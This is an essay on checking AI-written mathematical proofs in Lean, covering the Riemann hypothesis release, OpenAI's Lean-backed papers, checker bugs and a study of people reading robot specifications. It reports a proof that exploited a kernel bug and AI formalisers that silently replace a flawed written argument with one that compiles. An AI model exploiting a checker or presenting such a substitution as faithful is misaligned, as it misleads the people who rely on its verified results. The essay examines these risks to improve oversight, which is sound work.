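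People or AI models usually write long proofs as higher-level commands, which Lean turns into terms for the kernel to check. In an unfinished proof, the word `sorry` can stand in for a missing step. Lean treats the step as done but reports which theorems depend on a `sorry`.

Statements about advanced mathematics also need definitions, and most come from Mathlib, a shared library. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems, more than 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from over 700 contributors. Readers depend most on the definitions being correct, because the kernel can't detect a wrong one.

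### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published a guide to claims of this kind, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He wanted readers to ask four things about any body of Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement mean the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematics?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, rather than something that only looks like it?
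4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker?

Only the question about meaning requires a person, who must know both Lean and the mathematics. The certificate, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), answered yes to the first three of the four questions and no to the last.

### Reading the statement

Mathlib already contained a definition called `RiemannHypothesis`, two lines long, and the certificate relies on the fact that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It breaks down as follows:

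| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number *s*, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at *s*, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 or a further negative even number, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and *s* is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of *s* is ½. |

A reader can test such a statement by removing a clause and seeing what changes. *The Twenty Lines*, Artificial Wasteland's web page on the release, does this with computer-checked proofs. Without the clause about even numbers, the statement is false, because −2 is a zero and its real part isn't ½.

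The clause `s ≠ 1` excludes the point 1, where the zeta function has no value because it grows without limit as *s* approaches 1. But every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so Mathlib's zeta function takes a meaningless value at 1, about −0.977. The first formal statement that the number theorist David Loeffler announced lacked this clause, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the meaningless value had happened to be 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false only because of that value. A proof in Mathlib shows that the value isn't 0, so the statement means the same with or without the clause. Here experts found a possible fault by reading a formal statement, but they needed a calculation to learn that it was harmless.

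People had written and examined Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof. Alpöge had not written it, so nobody could suspect him or Claude of bending it to suit the argument. Those who examined it had no deadline and no famous claim to defend. Because the definition was already in Mathlib, software could also compare the new theorem with a fixed text.

Checking the statements of other theorems means reading far more code. On Xena, Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to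 have checked them carefully. He regards the existence of the proof as by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But a mistake can also make a theorem easier to prove, and a proof would not reveal that kind of mistake.

### The statements about Dirichlet L-functions

Alpöge's release also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which multiply each term of the zeta function's sum by a weight. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives an example in which the nth term's weight is +1 if n leaves remainder 1 after division by 4, −1 if it leaves remainder 3, and 0 if n is even, so the sum is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. The generalised hypothesis extends the Riemann hypothesis's claim about zeros to all these functions,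 and it implies that primes spread evenly among the possible remainders.

The release included its own formal statements of this, built from Mathlib's definitions. The central one covers every rule for assigning weights and every *s* whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. It states that if the L-function is zero at *s*, the real part of *s* is ½.

The word "strictly" matters because the statement would be false if it said "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0". With weights of 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, the function equals (1 − 1/2ˢ) times the zeta function. The first factor is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at *s* = 0 and at points spaced about 9.06 apart along the imaginary axis, all with real part 0. Number theorists usually consider only *primitive* functions, whose weights don't come from a smaller divisor, but that restriction alone wouldn't make the "at least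 0" version true. With division by 5 and weights 1, −1, −1, 1 for remainders 1 to 4, the function is primitive and still zero at *s* = 0.

A reader must also check that the inequalities don't exclude a genuine counterexample. Another statement in the release helps, because it rules out zeros everywhere to the right of ½. The only exception is the point 1 when the weights are those of the zeta function or a close variant, since the true function has no value there.

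Artificial Wasteland counts nineteen lines of statement for a reader to check, or twenty-four with the list of axioms. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, explains that two short files state the whole claim and the other 175,185 contain the proof.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis, and Naru News found that this was still the case on 26 November. Others read the Dirichlet statements. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to an account of why the formal wording matches what number theorists mean. The machine checks covered both results equally, but fewer people had read the Dirichlet wording, and all of them read it after the proof.

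### Compiling, comparing and rechecking the code

Even compiling a proof of this size takes a powerful computer. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on an earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof compiled without errors on the day of release. By the time of the certificate, dozens of people had also compiled them without errors, and their builds had produced identical exported proofs.

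Lean code can compile and still prove the wrong thing. It might redefine a symbol so that a line resembling the Riemann hypothesis means something trivial, or it might add an axiom that assumes the result. Lean's reference manual tells users to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and to check them with a tool called Comparator.

Comparator needs a *challenge* file written by a trusted person. For the Riemann proof, this file imported only Mathlib and contained the statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs. According to Lean's manual, Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where hostile code can do no damage, and exports the finished terms as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it replays the data through the kernel and checks that the proved statement matches the challenge. The user also lists the axioms that the proof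 may use. Here those were Lean's three standard ones: equivalent propositions are equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and elements related by a relation become equal in the quotient by that relation.

A second comparison tool, written separately as part of a checker called con-leche, gave the same answer. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. Without that check, someone could have kept the wording the same but changed the definitions it relies on.

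Several programs then rechecked the proof itself. Lean's kernel replayed every file. Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, accepted the export after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. Lean4lean accepted all the files, although five first hit its default time limit. Older builds of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, gave no verdict because the proof used a kind of definition they didn't support. The certificate issued the next day lists con-leche and con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof.

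Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo compiled the code again, listed its axioms, replayed it through the kernel and ran nanoda on it, all without errors. He and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude had helped to write the proof, but its report is not the only evidence. The checkers produced the results, and both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the work. Following Sutherland's instructions takes about 100 gigabytes of memory but doesn't require knowing number theory.

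On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It is about 76,000 lines long in a compact edition and 300,000 in one meant to be readable. Rubinstein's group ran the compact edition through Comparator with six kernels, and all six accepted it after five hours. His computers couldn't run Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

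The theorems are worded the same in the long and short proofs, but each proof uses its own version of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland found some differences among the lower-level definitions and acknowledged that he had not proved the two versions equivalent. The risk seems small, since people maintain both versions and either proof would be enough. Still, identical text in a formal language can in principle have two meanings, so a careful reader has to check which library it uses.

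### Bugs in the checkers

A kernel is a program and can have bugs. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts that Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI help, on 25 July 2026. The conjecture is that if you repeatedly halve a whole number when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. It exploited a bug in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, which define objects that contain collections of objects like themselves. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, from which Lean can derive any statement. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report.

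Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that nanoda had also accepted the false proof. Running several checkers helps only if they fail on different proofs. Here two programs written in different languages accepted the same false proof, so acceptance by several checkers is a weaker guarantee than it looks.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that Lean's developers then encouraged people to write more checkers, of which a public comparison site now lists 36, and began simplifying Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write. Breitner thought the real remedy was a *verified* checker, one with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. The existing project to build one, lean4lean, had not finished the underlying theory. Breitner first tried to write a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran, but he abandoned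 it because the bookkeeping made it too slow. He finished con-leche shortly before Alpöge's release. According to the certificate, con-leche and con-ron are both verified, relative to set theory.

Breitner considers deliberate exploitation by AI a theoretical concern so far, because he has not seen an AI agent try it without being asked. But an agent that keeps whatever the checker accepts could also hit a bug by accident if it tries enough proofs.

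Lean's logic could also be faulty, not just the program that implements it. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing and now cares most about the reliability of mathematics, addresses this by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. The paper shows that mathematicians can translate ordinary set theory into a logic of Lean's general kind, and translate a version of that logic back into set theory with added axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore mean a contradiction in the strengthened set theory, which would astonish most mathematicians. This reassures Hales somewhat, but Werner's result wouldn't have prevented the July bug, which was in the code. Con-leche's proof covers the code as well, so its verdict adds more than another unverified checker's would.

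### A human-written proof posted the same day

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a different proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, in the usual mathematical prose and symbols. Vakil said that Brian Conrad of Stanford had studied the draft closely for months and that it was "so far looking good".

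According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of various AI models. The draft runs to 940 pages and took Masullo about 12 years, according to *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Readers thought that one key calculation might be wrong and that one inference failed, and the section meant to give the final conclusion was still a placeholder. Masullo acknowledged that he had known of many errors and had planned to spend about a year on revisions.

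Comparing the formats using these two releases is unfair, because Vakil released an unfinished draft early in response to Alpöge's news, while Alpöge released a finished proof. However, Lean would have exposed the draft's missing conclusion at once, because it automatically flags any theorem that depends on a `sorry`, its placeholder for a missing proof.

Masullo's draft is also the one written in the notation most number theorists already use. An expert had spent months on it and still couldn't say for certain whether it was right, and its problems came to light when readers brought in AI. People settled the status of the Lean text, which was in less familiar notation, in about a day, so familiarity doesn't explain the difference.

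### Correctness without understanding

Many mathematicians feel that something is missing when a proof is released only in Lean. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they are. A proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow comes first because people can read it. A proof about the related Navier–Stokes equations comes second, since its strategy is clear but it still needs a properly written account. The Riemann proof, which is enormous and available only in Lean, comes last.

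In September, Tao (2026) had already warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. The answer itself has little practical use, since engineers and weather forecasters already know what their fluid simulations can and can't do. The value of the problem lay in what people would learn by solving it. The same month, 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

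Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, made a more personal version of the objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), a week before the Riemann release. He describes a proof as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a sceptic who resists it until compelled to accept it. Lean mechanises the sceptic's role. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

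He is right that someone who accepts the certificate defers to others, but mathematicians do this all the time, usually to a colleague or a couple of referees whose reading nobody can repeat exactly. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check on the Riemann proof, and a mistake in one person's run would show up when compared with other people's. The Lean and Mathlib communities had to decide whether the proof was correct, which they could do without knowing why the hypothesis is true. Wanting to understand why is a good reason to ask for a better account of the proof, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem.

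The formal text has also helped people work towards such an account. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components. The hard part is proving an upper bound on a certain weighted sum over primes. A zero of the zeta function to the right of ½ would make the sum exceed that bound. A zero to the left of ½ would have a mirror image on the right, so the bound rules out both. The guide's makers had Lean check the step from the bound to the hypothesis separately, so they knew that all the difficulty lay in the bound before they understood its proof.

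Lean has been used this way before. According to slides from the developers of Lean (2026), Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his proofs, and Johan Commelin led a team that checked it in Lean. The team verified and simplified the argument without fully understanding it, using Lean to see what each part needed.

Explaining the Riemann proof will take longer. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, but it leaves the main estimate unproved and reduces it to thirteen further hypotheses. Nine days after the release, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. It relies on three published results that it doesn't reprove, and Lean has checked the deduction from them. The paper's listed author is the company Axiom Math, so AI may have done much of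 the work of absorbing the new ideas, and the extension is weaker evidence than usual that people understand them.

An ordinary written proof would not have helped reviewers more. According to Torres, the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take one reader about ten working years at five minutes a page. Experts instead read about twenty lines of Lean and left the other 17 million to the checkers. For the Riemann hypothesis itself, they had finished most of that reading before the proof existed. They used their knowledge of number theory to judge what the lines meant, and of Lean to notice traps such as the value at 1.

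## AI-written mathematics papers accompanied by Lean code

Alpöge released his proof without a paper, so readers had only the code to judge. Six weeks earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased AI model, many of them with Lean code. The papers are written in the notation most mathematicians already use, and Lean can check the code. That check doesn't always cover what the paper says, because the code sometimes leaves out the paper's theorem or its argument.

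### Counting the papers with Lean code

OpenAI's 722 papers address 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, and that "many of the proofs" have Lean versions, with more to follow. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

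Published counts of the formalised share seem to conflict. On 8 October Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), a French news article, counted 162 verified manuscripts out of 722, or 22%. Two days later Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, and in November Buzzard wrote on Xena that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. The French figure probably counts problems rather than papers, since 162 is 44% of 372. "Some Lean code" is also a looser test than a complete certificate, and OpenAI had promised to add more code in the meantime. Buzzard's post mentions 290 theorems with Lean code, a count that doesn't convert neatly into papers or problems. A little under half of the release had some formal support.

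On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch, the error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Formalisation is well suited to catching this kind of error, since a Lean translation that followed the argument step by step would have failed at the wrong sign. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable, because all three came from a single mistake, and about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a randomly placed mistake would more likely than not be in one of those. By 10 October Leech and colleagues had counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

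### Lean statements that differ from the paper's theorem

On Xena, Buzzard illustrates his question about the meaning of a Lean statement with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. With the variables renamed, his Lean version is:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
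```

This looks right, but ℕ, Lean's type of natural numbers, includes 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Ruling out that one case isn't enough to repair it:

| Condition added | Counterexample with n = 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 0³ + 0³ = 0³ |
| z > 0 | 0³ + 1³ = 1³ |
| x > 0 | 1³ + 0³ = 1³ |
| x > 0 and y > 0 | None: this is Fermat's Last Theorem |

Lean compiles the faulty version because defining a statement doesn't assert that it is true. But an AI couldn't prove it, and somebody would probably find out why. An error that makes the theorem too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the code had the right conditions on *x* and *y* but *n* = 3 instead of *n* ≥ 3. That statement is true, an AI could prove it, and Lean would accept the proof, even though it would cover only the case that Euler tackled in the eighteenth century.

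Some of OpenAI's Lean code has a similar problem. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and sometimes it proves only intermediate results. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but not the headline result. Another mathematician, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture that relates spaces to algebraic structures called higher groupoids, has the same problem.

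OpenAI never claimed that the code proved these main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalisations were still incomplete. But a reader who assumed that the Lean code proved the main theorem would be wrong in 38 of 290 cases (13%). *OpenAI Math Collection* puts a "Lean" badge beside each group of papers with a formalisation, and the badge doesn't show which theorem the code proves.

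The other 252 or so theorems still need a reader who can judge whether the formal wording is right. Leech and colleagues report that on 10 October nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later Buzzard wrote that people still hadn't done the necessary tests systematically, though he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

### Statements that depend on thousands of lines

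Some Lean statements take far more work to read than others. One of the October papers takes 199 pages to prove that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which also follows from the Riemann hypothesis, proved the next month. Leech and colleagues report that the paper's Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room to rig the statement.

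The Hodge conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups are at the other extreme, with thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard attributes the length of the Hodge statement to gaps in Mathlib, which lacks some of the objects the conjecture mentions, so somebody has to define them first. The file that states the classification imports more than 250,000 lines of code from over 900 files. A reader needs only 5,600 of those lines, about 2%, but reading them at a minute a line would still take 93 hours.

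As with the Fermat statement, a failed proof would expose only some of the possible errors in those lines. The theorem says that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the largest being the Monster. If the code's definition of the Monster described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list and nobody could prove the theorem. But if the mistaken definition were a condition that every group satisfies, the theorem would become trivial and Lean would accept a proof of it. A short proof would make mathematicians suspicious, though, because they know the classification is extremely hard.

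### Lean proofs that differ from the written argument

Even when the formal statement is correct, its Lean proof can differ from the proof in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, explain how this happens in *autoformalisation*, in which AI translates ordinary mathematical prose into a formal language. The AI drafts Lean code using the written proof as a guide, then revises the code until Lean accepts it. No step compares the accepted code with the written proof, and if that proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

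They tried this on GPT-6 Astra with a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1. The false proof rests on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and the claim that both factors are at least 0. At *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but that product equals −1. The correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), proves the statement because a square is never negative and *x* + 1 ≥ 0 when *x* ≥ −1.

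The user asked the chatbot to write the false argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It worked out the correct factors and returned a valid proof. A proof along those lines could read:

```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have factors : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [factors]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
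```

The line that begins with `have` states the factorisation, and `ring` checks it by ordinary algebra. If that line had stated the false factorisation, the code wouldn't have compiled, so a faithful translation would have exposed the mistake. A user who checked only that the chatbot's code compiled would have concluded that the original argument was sound.

The AI can also replace a correct argument. Another of their examples concerns a symmetric matrix *A*, a square table of numbers that stays the same when rows and columns swap places. The claim is that the diagonal entries of *A*² add up to at least 0. The written proof first changes coordinates so that only the diagonal entries of *A* can differ from 0. GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof skips that step and uses the fact that the total is the sum of the squares of all the entries of *A*. This proof is shorter and arguably better, but it doesn't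 check the change of coordinates.

The same could have happened with OpenAI's sign error. If the theorem was true anyway, an AI formalising the paper might have found a way around the mistake, and the broken argument would have appeared alongside valid Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues point out that having an AI turn the Lean proof back into prose wouldn't solve this, because someone would have to check that translation too.

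### The Navier–Stokes estimate

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI announced the solution in September and published a paper and Lean code. It proved that solutions of the three-dimensional equations of fluid flow can blow up, meaning they stop being smooth after a finite time.

One mismatch between the paper and its Lean code is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns the equation *N*φ = *F* on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined). Here *F* is a smooth function with average 0, and *N*φ is the rate of change of the unknown function φ in a fixed direction. In the paper, the lemma bounds the size of φ and its first *m* derivatives in terms of the size of *F* and its first *m* + 4 derivatives, while the Lean version uses the first *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*.

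To see where these numbers come from, split *F* into waves and write |*k*| for the size of a wave's frequency. Three things determine how much a wave of high frequency contributes to the *m*th derivatives of φ:

- Solving the equation divides each wave by a number that may be small, which multiplies the wave by at most about |*k*|.
- Taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by about |*k*|ᵐ.
- If *F* has *r* bounded derivatives, the wave's original size is at most about |*k*|⁻ʳ.

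The product is |*k*| to the power *m* + 1 − *r*, and the bound works if the sum of these contributions over all frequencies is finite. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of a given size grows in proportion to that size, so the power must be below −2. The power is −3 when *r* = *m* + 4 and −4 when *r* = *m* + 5, so both versions work.

The paper's version is stronger because it requires less information about *F*. If *F* is a wave that repeats 1,000 times across the square, its fifth derivative is more than 6,000 times as large as its fourth, so the Lean bound is looser by that factor, apart from constants. The Lean bound is still good enough for OpenAI's Lean proof of the main theorem. The paper's version looks correct, judging by the calculation above, but the Lean code that Bastounis and colleagues cite doesn't prove it.

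The paper and the Lean code also differ in an argument that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds one effect of the pressure using a single measure of the difference between the solutions, while the Lean version also needs a measure of how steeply that difference varies. The paper cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, whereas the Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operation and makes up for it with an extra derivative. This isn't surprising, because Lean code can use a published theorem only if somebody has formalised it.

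Bastounis and colleagues describe comparing the two texts by hand as delicate and very time-consuming. When they pointed GPT-6 Astra to the passage, it also found each of these mismatches in a little over three minutes. AI could therefore make it much less work to find places where a paper and its code differ, although a person would still have to confirm them.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem despite these mismatches, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They argue that the code doesn't verify the paper's intermediate steps, so the paper needs the same peer review as any other. That seems right, but the referees have a narrower job than usual. They already know that the theorem is true, so they need to check whether the written argument shows why.

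Bastounis and colleagues call the mismatches "mistranslations", which may be a little harsh on OpenAI. The company describes the code in its repository as formalising "the results presented in" its papers, which could mean the main theorems and not every lemma. But a reader who sees a paper next to Lean code can easily assume that the code covers every lemma, and accepting a faulty lemma for that reason would be overreliance.

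Such gaps may become more common because of the order in which people now publish. The day after the announcement, Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) described researchers using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Alpöge, held back one result because its Lean check hadn't finished. If the readable version comes later, its authors have good reason to simplify the argument, and Lean won't have checked the simplified steps.

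### A limit on automatic translation

Bastounis and colleagues also offer a theoretical result, which they summarise by saying that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem". It starts from a definition of a number that may not exist. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial in *n* and several other variables, and defines *m* as the smallest natural number *n* for which no natural-number values of the other variables make the polynomial 0. It then sets *r* = 1/(*m* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but *m* and *r* exist only if at least one *n* meets that condition.

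With the polynomial *x* + *y* − *n*, no such *m* exists, because setting *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 makes the polynomial 0 for every *n*. An AI can still produce a Lean version that compiles. Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so *m* becomes 0, *r* becomes 1, and the identity reduces to 4 = 4. The code proves a true statement about a number that the textbook never defined. The filler value that Mathlib gives the zeta function at 1 could have caused similar trouble.

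Bastounis and colleagues prove that, with at least nine other variables, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether *m* exists. This holds even for an algorithm that could use a solution to the halting problem (determining whether a given program will ever stop). They measure difficulty by how many nested limits an algorithm must take to reach the answer. The halting problem scores 1 and the polynomial problem scores 2. More complicated definitions score 3, 4 and so on without end, so a translator that could handle them all would have to solve problems harder than any with a finite score.

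The result describes the worst case and doesn't predict how often translation fails. It applies to a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists. It doesn't apply to a translator that may reply "I can't tell", which would often be the sensible reply. Human translators can't decide every case either, since no known method lets people solve problems that no algorithm can. A careful person would probably write the doubtful assumption into the Lean statement, as in "if *m* exists, then…", so that readers could see it. The Navier–Stokes mismatches arose because the Lean code took a different route to the theorem, not because any definitions were undecidable.

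### How often translations are faithful

The faithfulness of a Lean translation is harder to measure than whether it compiles, and the result can depend heavily on who judges it. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in around 500,000 lines of code. Meta checked the translations for faithfulness, but Bastounis and colleagues report that other AI systems did most of the checking.

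Readers from the Lean community were much less impressed. Meta had claimed that its system formalised 56% of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy looked through them, couldn't find one without a fatal error, and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent examined the algebraic geometry material, for which Meta's website gave a figure of about 60%. The system had completed what appeared to be exactly the parts already in Mathlib, and had failed on the rest.

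Both readers were posting in an online discussion, not running a controlled evaluation, and McCarthy's figure covers one book out of 26. Still, the gap between 56% and 0% is too wide for strictness alone to explain. It suggests that the AI judges missed errors that a Lean expert could see, which matters for OpenAI's papers because AI is also the cheapest way to check hundreds of formal statements. Nugent's observation is also worrying, because when a textbook theorem is already in Mathlib, people have written and checked the definitions, but new research often needs new ones. A high score on familiar material may therefore be weak evidence about the cases where a reader most needs help.

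Experts have caught some bad statements quickly. Buzzard says that a mathematician who knows Lean would spot the error in his faulty Fermat statement, and McCarthy and Nugent found Meta's errors by reading. These examples show that expert reading can work, but not how often, because nobody knows how many wrong statements the same experts would have missed. The faulty Fermat statement is also two lines long and concerns a theorem that every mathematician knows, so it is much easier to check than the definition of an obscure finite group.

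### Reading the formal statement and the paper separately

An earlier OpenAI release shows how to make checking manageable for the reader. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the ten results OpenAI published in August. People prepared the papers with the help of the AI model, which then formalised each argument in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that one file in the release lists twelve main results, with the exact name of each Lean statement, its location and the axioms its proof uses. A reader can check the translation into Lean by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The same file lists the review status as "agent-reviewed", which noze takes to mean that peer review has not begun.

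With a list like this, a mathematician can compare each formal statement with the theorem in the paper and trace any definitions that don't come from Mathlib. This would reveal a case like paper 194, where the code proves a corollary. If the formal statement is right and the machine checks succeed, anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't need to read the paper.

The paper is a separate proposal from the Lean code, and people who want to use its methods have to judge it separately. For instance, a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 from the Navier–Stokes paper can rely on Lean for the version with five extra derivatives, but they need to check the calculation for the version with four themselves or have someone formalise it.

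## An experiment on people checking robot rules in temporal logic

Researchers have measured how often people misjudge formal rules for robots, though nobody knows how many wrong Lean statements an expert reader would miss. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people short specifications of a robot's behaviour and asked whether a robot that obeyed them would always win a simple game. On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Putting the rules into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference.

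The three researchers, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tested a common belief in *formal methods*, the field that uses mathematical logic to specify and check systems. Some AI systems express what they have learned as logical formulas, and many researchers have written that people can read these formulas and tell whether the system's behaviour is acceptable. This belief is close to the claim that formal notation makes AI proposals easier to oversee.

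### How signal temporal logic works

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time, such as a robot's distance from an obstacle. It has two main operators:

- G[a,b](p), "always", means that the condition p holds at every step from a to b.
- F[a,b](p), "eventually", means that p holds at one or more steps from a to b.

Suppose a robot has to reach a flag without an opponent catching it. An AI system could propose this specification, where ∧ means "and":

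```
G[0,10](distance to opponent > 1)  ∧  F[0,15](distance to flag = 0)
```

In English, the robot must stay more than 1 unit from the opponent during steps 0 to 10 and reach the flag by step 15. This sounds safe. But suppose the robot moves at most one square per step on a grid, and the opponent catches it whenever they are 1 unit apart or closer, counting distance in moves. The robot starts at square (0, 0), the opponent stands still at (10, 0), and the flag is at (10, 2). The robot could wait for three steps, walk straight at the opponent, and then turn towards the flag:

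| Step | Robot's square | Distance to opponent | Distance to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | (7, 0) | 3 | 5 |
| 12 | (9, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| 15 | (10, 2) | 2 | 0 |

This path satisfies the whole formula, but the opponent catches the robot at step 12, after the keep-away rule has expired. Changing the 10 to 15 fixes the specification. The fault is easy to miss because good plans also satisfy the faulty version. For example, the robot could move up two squares and then along the row to the flag, never coming closer than 2 units to the opponent. A reader who considers only that plan will approve the specification.

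A specification can also be too strict. If the flag were at (10, 1), right next to the opponent, no plan could satisfy the corrected version, because the robot would have to reach the flag while staying more than 1 unit from the opponent.

### What the participants did

Siu and colleagues recruited volunteers from the general public and emailed research groups in formal methods to find experts. After a tutorial and practice questions, each person judged 30 cases from a set of 60. A case consisted of a starting position in a capture-the-flag game and a specification for the blue team, which had to take a flag and carry it home while avoiding red players who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

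- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because blue could satisfy it and still lose.

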